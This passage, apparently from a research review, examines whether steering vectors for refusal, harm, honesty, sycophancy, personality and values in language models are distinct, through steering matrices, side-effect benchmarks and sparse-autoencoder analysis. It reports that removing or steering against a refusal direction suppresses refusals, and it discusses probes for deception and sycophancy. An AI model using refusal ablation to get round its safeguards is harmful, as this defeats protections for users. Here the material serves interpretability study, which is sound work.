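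This might suggest that the usual refusal direction mostly measures harm, but another result complicates that reading. The researchers subtracted activations for answered requests from those for refused ones, once for harmful requests and once for benign ones. They then compared the two resulting directions with a "gold" reference version of the usual refusal direction. The cosine was 0.68 for the direction from harmful requests and 0.39 for the one from benign requests. If each activation were just the sum of a harm part and a refusal part, both subtractions would leave only the refusal part, and the two cosines would be equal. Refusing a dangerous request and refusing an innocent one may therefore involve partly different processes, although the requests in the two comparisons also differ in topic, which could account for some of the gap.

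#### Perpendicular but connected

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, also found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. In Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, the cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. At layer 11, the cosines for six individual languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.15.

These cosines may exaggerate the separation. Kompella and Mahajan built their harm direction from activations at the user's prompt and their refusal direction from activations at the model's verdict. A single property can have different directions at different tokens, so some of the difference may come from token position. *HARC* (2026) shows that the cosine between harmfulness and refusal also varies by layer, peaking around layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B and then dropping in the late layers.

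Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with a related property, moral judgment, and avoided the problem of position by building both directions at the token just before the reply. The cosine between the two directions was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen2.5 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1. However, activations at that token vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Random directions can reach cosines of 0.4 or 0.5 there, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship. An intervention on OLMo-3 gives stronger evidence that the two are distinct, because removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's moral judgments.

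Separate directions can still be parts of one process. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of Sarvam's reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of benign ones. The harm signal evidently leads to refusal, even though the harm and refusal directions are almost perpendicular.

The distinction also helps explain why a model can be less safe in some languages than in others. Sarvam's harm directions were nearly the same across languages, with cosines of about 0.90 between English and the five Indian languages. Yet models like it often answer harmful requests in those languages that they would refuse in English. A probe for harmful requests could work well in all six languages without detecting this difference in behavior.

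## Does steering along one named direction change the behavior named by another?

Steering is a causal version of the discriminant test. Researchers add one direction to a model's activations, then measure several behaviors. If honesty and harmlessness are distinct inside a model, an honesty vector should change honesty more than it changes harmlessness.

The results form a steering matrix, with a row for each direction and a column for each behavior. In this invented example, each entry is the change in a behavior, in standard deviations.

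| Vector added | Honesty | Sycophancy | Harmlessness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | **+0.9** | −0.5 | +0.1 | 1.8 |
| Sycophancy | −0.4 | **+0.8** | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Harmlessness | +0.6 | −0.2 | **+0.5** | 0.83 |

Selectivity compares a vector's intended effect with its largest side effect, ignoring signs:

selectivity = |change in the named behavior| / largest |change in any other behavior|

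A value above 1 means the vector changes the behavior it is named for more than any other measured behavior. Mittal and colleagues' ratio for organizational values is more lenient because it divides by the average side effect, which can be small even when one side effect is large.

The harmlessness vector fails this test because it changes honesty more than harmlessness. The harmlessness column alone doesn't show this failure, since the vector has the largest effect of the three there. The table uses standard deviations because comparing effects along a row requires comparable units for the behaviors. To compare effects down a column, the researcher must add the vectors at comparable strengths.

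The sign of each effect also matters. An honesty vector should reduce sycophancy, because being honest and avoiding sycophancy partly overlap. The ratio treats this predicted effect like any other side effect, so it can't replace a prediction about which behaviors should change together.

### Five agent traits and one axis

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) contains a steering matrix. Yap built vectors for five traits of AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Yap tested Qwen3.5 35B on 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help.

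No vector had a selectivity above 1. The autonomy vector changed autonomy by 0.94 standard deviations and tool use by 1.00. The persistence and risk vectors each changed autonomy by 1.29, but changed the behaviors they are named after by only 0.52 and 0.40. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly control whether the model acts independently or defers to the user.

However, the choice of behavioral measures exaggerates the overlap. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything and as deferential if it asks at least once. These measures are exact opposites, so every vector changes both by the same amount, and the autonomy and deference vectors couldn't have had a selectivity above 1.

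A run also counts as autonomous if the steered model breaks down and calls no tools. In Yap's summary of the risk vector results, 70% of steered runs had no tool calls, compared with 38% of unsteered runs. Some of the 1.29 may therefore reflect breakdown rather than independence. The behavioral measures in the columns of a steering matrix need discriminant evidence too, because without it a researcher can't tell whether the vectors overlap or only the measures do.

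### Side effects across nine areas of safety

The broadest study of side effects is *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18 datasets in nine areas:

- refusal of harmful requests
- implicit bias and explicit bias
- intrinsic hallucination (contradicting the supplied text) and extrinsic hallucination (making unsupported claims)
- social behaviors, including sycophancy and describing oneself as human-like
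- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, including common misconceptions
- normative judgment, covering everyday morality and political views

Siu and colleagues used five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The methods differ in how they find a direction (a difference of means or the direction of greatest variation) and in how they apply it. The researchers steered toward five targets: less refusal, as a test of robustness, and less of each kind of bias and hallucination. They then measured all nine areas with two formulas:

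effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score), over the target's datasets

entanglement = √ average of (steered score − original score)², over all other datasets

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of the side effects, whether good or bad.

Side effects were largest for social behaviors and normative judgment, at more than 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points. In the worst case, performance on a social behavior fell by 76%. Steering against refusal had the most widespread side effects, and sycophancy was among the behaviors that worsened most consistently.

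Some side effects had opposite signs in different models. Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma agree more with left-leaning opinions and Llama more with right-leaning ones. The largest political shifts from hallucination steering were 28 points to the left and 25 to the right. If hallucination and political leaning were one construct, we would expect the political shift to have the same sign in both models.

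Even within one model, the side effects of steering depended on the method. In Llama, two methods reduced extrinsic hallucination, but one also reduced intrinsic hallucination and the other increased it. Siu and colleagues conclude that entanglement depends on the combination of method, model and target.

Side effects also depend on steering strength. Their standard procedure rejects any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target reduced side effects for most targets but didn't eliminate them.

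Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to compare methods. This ratio resembles selectivity but can be misleading, because only effectiveness is adjusted for the room to improve. Suppose a bias score rises from 90% to 92%, and every other score also changes by 2 points. Effectiveness is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20 and entanglement is 0.02, so the ratio is 10 even though all the scores changed by the same amount. Some of their bias results had ratios above 7 despite an effectiveness below 20%.

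The study also has no vectors for honesty or sycophancy. It shows that steering with other vectors changes these behaviors, but not whether steering with honesty or sycophancy vectors would change them more.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors, which researchers build from prompts that encourage or discourage a character trait, may be partly entangled with refusal. In its experiments, the side effects mostly improved safety, except for sycophancy in a Llama model, though each result comes from a single run.

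### Traits that ought to move together

Personality psychology supplies traits and predictions about how they relate. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 13 models toward and away from openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They increased the steering strength in ten steps and, at each step, scored all five traits from the models' written answers to questions about what they would do in various situations.

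They summarize the side effects as leakage, λ. For each target trait, they correlate its scores with those of every other trait as the steering strength increases. They average the correlations for steering toward and away from the target, take the absolute value, and average again over all pairs. Leakage was 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 in Qwen3 8B.

Blas and colleagues describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the target, but correlations don't measure this. Suppose the target rises from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale while another trait rises linearly with it from 3.0 to 3.1. Their correlation is 1, but the slope, which does measure this movement, is only 0.025 points for each point of the target.

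Their selection of data also raises the correlations. They kept only trends for which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variation, which means a correlation with steering strength of at least 0.87 in magnitude. Any two such trends must correlate with each other by at least 0.5 in magnitude. Traits that barely moved would often fail, because small random fluctuations rarely follow a line. About 96% of the target trends passed, but only 56% of the others did. λ can still fall below 0.5, because it averages the correlations from steering toward and away from a trait, and opposite signs cancel.

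Blas and colleagues report that steering affects the target trait most. That may well be true, but λ can't show it, because an average of correlations can't exceed 1.

The signs of the correlations are more informative. In people, conscientiousness and agreeableness tend to rise together while neuroticism falls, and extraversion tends to rise with openness. The steered models matched this pattern in 46% of cases. A case counted as a match only if all the relevant correlations, up to four, had the right sign. With four, random signs would all be right only one time in 16. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were positively correlated in 10 of the 13 models, as predicted, but conscientiousness and neuroticism had the predicted negative correlation in only one.

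*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed prediction, that steering vectors follow the circle of values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory places compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence is near universalism, for example, while self-direction conflicts with conformity. The paper spaced 20 values 18 degrees apart. If steering vectors followed the circle exactly, their cosine similarity would be 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five places apart and −1 for opposites.

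They built vectors for all 20 values in Qwen3.5 9B and subtracted the average vector to keep a component shared by all the values from dominating the comparison. For methods based on differences between activations, the rank correlation between actual and predicted similarities reached 0.51 in the base model and 0.33 in the chat version. For methods that optimize a vector to produce the desired answers, the correlations were not statistically distinguishable from zero, although these vectors steered comparably well.

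A correlation of 0.51 is a moderate match to the theory. The reported *p*-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it treats the 190 pairs of values as independent when they come from only 20 vectors. Still, the vectors that better followed the circle also had more sensible side effects, raising compatible values and lowering opposing ones. These side effects support the vectors' names, since separate but related values should affect each other this way.

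### Good readers that steer poorly

A steering matrix can also fail because the chosen vectors don't steer. Yap's probes for tool use and risk calibration read the same layer and predict their labels almost equally well (*R*² of 0.792 and 0.795), but their directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine of −0.02). The tool-use vector made the model call more tools on its own initiative, while the risk vector only suppressed its usual behavior of asking the user.

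Bajwa and Poesio found similar mismatches with their probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. They steered with three directions for each property: a difference of means, a logistic regression, and a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. They measured the effect with a "readout", in which the steered model read a transcript without the property and answered yes or no when asked if the property was present. A score of 0 means steering had no effect on this judgment, and 1 means it moved the judgment as far as a transcript with the property would. They also had another model rate the steered model's own replies from 1 to 10.

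Logistic regression was slightly better than the difference of means at detecting high stakes in real conversations (AUROC of 0.77 against 0.74). But at the highest steering strength, steering with it shifted the readout by only 0.32, compared with 1.34 for the difference of means. A logistic-regression probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on one deception test, but adding the corresponding directions made the model slightly less likely to judge a transcript deceptive.

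A difference of means taken at the last token detected sycophancy best, while the attention-based direction steered the readout best. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token direction, so this reversal may reflect which directions they tested. It may also reflect the data, because the sycophantic and candid replies in their examples differ mainly in the last few words, and averaging over the whole reply dilutes that difference.

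Steering often affected the readout and the replies differently. Steering along the difference of means for high stakes changed the model's judgment of unfamiliar conversations but hardly changed what it wrote. Steering along the difference of means for sycophancy, at one setting, raised the rating of its replies on mathematics questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. The same setting moved the readout strongly in the opposite direction and lowered the coherence of the replies to 4.2 out of 10. An AI judge produced these ratings from 24 replies per setting, and nobody checked them against human ratings.

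Which column a vector fills can therefore depend on whether the behavior is judging a transcript to be sycophantic or giving sycophantic replies. Bajwa and Poesio tested each vector only on the behavior it was named for, the diagonal of the matrix, so nobody knows whether their deception vectors would have changed sycophancy just as much.

### Why side effects don't prove a shared construct

Steering for one behavior may also change another because the vector mixes the two, even if the model doesn't link them. Suppose one number in the activation controls honesty and another, independent number controls harmlessness. A contrast between good and bad characters might produce the vector (1, 0.8), which changes both. In the same model, a contrast that isolates honesty might produce (1, 0), which changes only honesty.

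Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may also explain the side effects in their benchmark. A model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which would force unrelated features to overlap slightly. Steering one would then disturb others. They offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet traced the side effects to particular overlapping features.

One property can also cause another without being the same thing. In a steering matrix, Kompella and Mahajan's harm direction would have a large, real side effect on refusal, but judging harm and refusing would still be separate steps.

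Steering vectors can also change how a model answers tests in general. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested steered models on rules the models already handled well, and found that steering meant to repair a model's reasoning often just biased it toward certain answer labels. If tests of honesty and harmlessness both use "yes" as the good answer, a vector that promotes "yes" will appear to improve both.

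### Why clean steering doesn't prove a separate one

The absence of a side effect is weak evidence when a behavior had no room to change. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steered a model toward ten personality traits and scored the expression of each from 0 to 100. The unsteered model already scored 93.5 for dependability, and even the dependability vector didn't raise that score. Any other vector would also have seemed to have no effect on dependability in a test that looked only for an increase. Starting rates caused the same problem in the experiments that seemed to steer agreement and praise separately.

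Some behaviors are also harder to steer than others. At the same nominal strength, the nervousness vector raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8, while the self-interest vector raised the self-interest score only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on self-interest to safety training. Another vector could therefore leave self-interest almost unchanged even if it shared much with the self-interest vector.

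Successful steering doesn't show that a vector is named correctly either. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a part of the activation space in three models that seemed to represent whether arithmetic was correct, because changing it could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. But on new examples, a probe reading that part predicted the model's own verdict perfectly and the correct verdict only at chance, so "the model's answer" would have been a better name for it than "truth". Conversely, the general truth directions that Ying and colleagues found could detect truth but didn't help steer the model toward it.

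### Many vectors can have the same effect

Even a vector that changes exactly the right behavior need not be the model's own direction for it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical argument for this. A parameter is identifiable if the observable data allow only one value for it. The argument that steering vectors are not identifiable has three steps:

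1. For a small steering strength α, the change in the model's output scores is roughly α*Jv*. Here *v* is the steering vector, and the matrix *J* records how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation.
2. Suppose the later layers ignore some direction *n*, so that *Jn* = 0. Then *J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv*, and adding *n* to the steering vector changes nothing in the output.
3. The same is true for any multiple of *n*, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as *v*.

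For example, suppose each activation has three numbers and the later layers ignore the third. Adding (1, 0, 3) then has the same effect as adding (1, 0, −3), though the cosine similarity of the two vectors is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Someone comparing only their angles would conclude that they were near opposites.

The proof requires a single direction that has no effect on the model's output for any prompt, even though *J* changes from prompt to prompt. Such a direction isn't guaranteed to exist, because a language model has many more output scores than numbers in an activation. The evidence offered for one is indirect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the middle-layer activations for 200 prompts varied noticeably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 prompts can reveal variation in at most 199 dimensions, and steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still change the output.

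The experiments support the weaker conclusion that ordinary tests of behavior often can't distinguish a steering vector from the same vector with a random perpendicular one added, although the two aren't strictly equivalent. The addition usually made a negligible difference to how automatic classifiers scored five traits, including truthfulness and agreeableness. But the models' output scores did change. For truthfulness in Llama, steering moved them a distance of 206, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them another 121. In Qwen2.5 3B, the second distance was slightly larger than the first (118 against 113).

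Two rows of a steering matrix can match even if their vectors have low cosine similarity. It is safer to infer that vectors differ when their effects differ, because two vectors that reliably have different effects at the same strength must differ in some part that the model uses.

### Reducing sycophancy without a sycophancy vector

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared three persona vectors, for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge, with a vector built specifically for sycophancy. The persona vectors came from the library that accompanies *The Assistant Axis*. Each is the difference between a model playing the role and the same model as its default assistant, so it was built without reference to sycophancy. The sycophancy vector is a difference of means from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

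Kelkar and colleagues tested steering on philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one matching that opinion. They measured how much steering changed the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. On average, the three persona vectors produced 68% of the sycophancy vector's reduction in this log ratio in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B. Yet no persona vector had a cosine similarity with the sycophancy vector above 0.17 in magnitude.

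In Gemma, the signs of the cosines rule out a small overlap between the vectors as a simple explanation for the drop in sycophancy. The three persona vectors have zero or positive cosines with the sycophancy vector, which points toward sycophancy, so adding them would, if anything, push the model slightly toward sycophancy along that direction. In Qwen, the overlap has the right sign to explain the drop, but the cosines are only about 0.11 or less.

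The evidence is stronger in Gemma for another reason. Random vectors of the same length hardly affected sycophancy there, and each persona vector's effect was 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and the persona vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The 98% may therefore partly reflect Qwen's response to any disturbance, and so may the effect of the sycophancy vector used as the baseline.

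In a small test, Qwen with the skeptic or judge vector still gave the correct fact in response to all eight true and all eight false claims, so the persona vectors didn't simply make it disagree with everything. Three of the 16 answers with the devil's advocate vector were unclear.

Skepticism and sycophancy may be separate constructs, and making a model more skeptical may also make it less sycophantic. Alternatively, these vectors and the sycophancy vector may act on the same later process despite their different directions. The low cosines fit both interpretations, and Kelkar and colleagues say that low cosines don't establish separate mechanisms.

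The persona names also did not reliably indicate what the vectors do. Vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator did not reliably increase sycophancy. Steering toward a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering *away* from those roles reduced it.

### Looking inside a steering vector

If researchers can't tell from behavior what a vector represents, they can try breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognizable concept. If a vector for weddings works by adding the model's representation of weddings, the wedding feature should be prominent in the breakdown.

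In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla ran this test for 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly above chance for any combination of method and layer. Some vectors seemed to align with features, but mostly formatting and syntax features. The vectors that changed behavior most, which Shukla trained by optimization, were nearly perpendicular to the features for their own concepts.

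The autoencoder may cause some of this failure. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) broke down a corrigibility vector in the same model and compared the result with that for a vector of all zeros. Four of the top five features were the same. The strongest had a value of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zero vector, so it gave almost no information about corrigibility.

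Mayne and colleagues say the problem arises because autoencoders are trained on ordinary activations, which contain a large constant background. The autoencoder adds fixed amounts to compensate for this background. Subtracting negative examples from positive ones removes the background from a steering vector, so the fixed amounts outweigh the vector's own contribution, and lengthening the vector doesn't restore the background.

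Autoencoders also can't assign negative values to features. Of the features active on the corrigibility examples, 51% were stronger on the negative examples. A steering vector should reduce these features, but the autoencoder gives them a value of zero. It can also activate an unrelated feature instead, if that feature points in roughly the opposite direction. Mayne and colleagues suggest breaking down the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the results.

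These problems could explain low recovery rates when a researcher feeds steering vectors directly into an autoencoder. They don't explain why Shukla's most effective vectors were nearly perpendicular to the matching features, since comparing two directions doesn't require the autoencoder to process the vector. But that comparison depends on choosing the right feature for each concept, and under the non-identifiability argument, a vector at a large angle to a feature can have much the same effect.

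*sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* extracted "truthful" features from sycophancy vectors in a Phi model and tested them on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam. Single features responded most strongly to the correct answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance and 68.8% accuracy for the model itself. A vector named for sycophancy can therefore contain information about which answer is correct, even when no user has offered an opinion.
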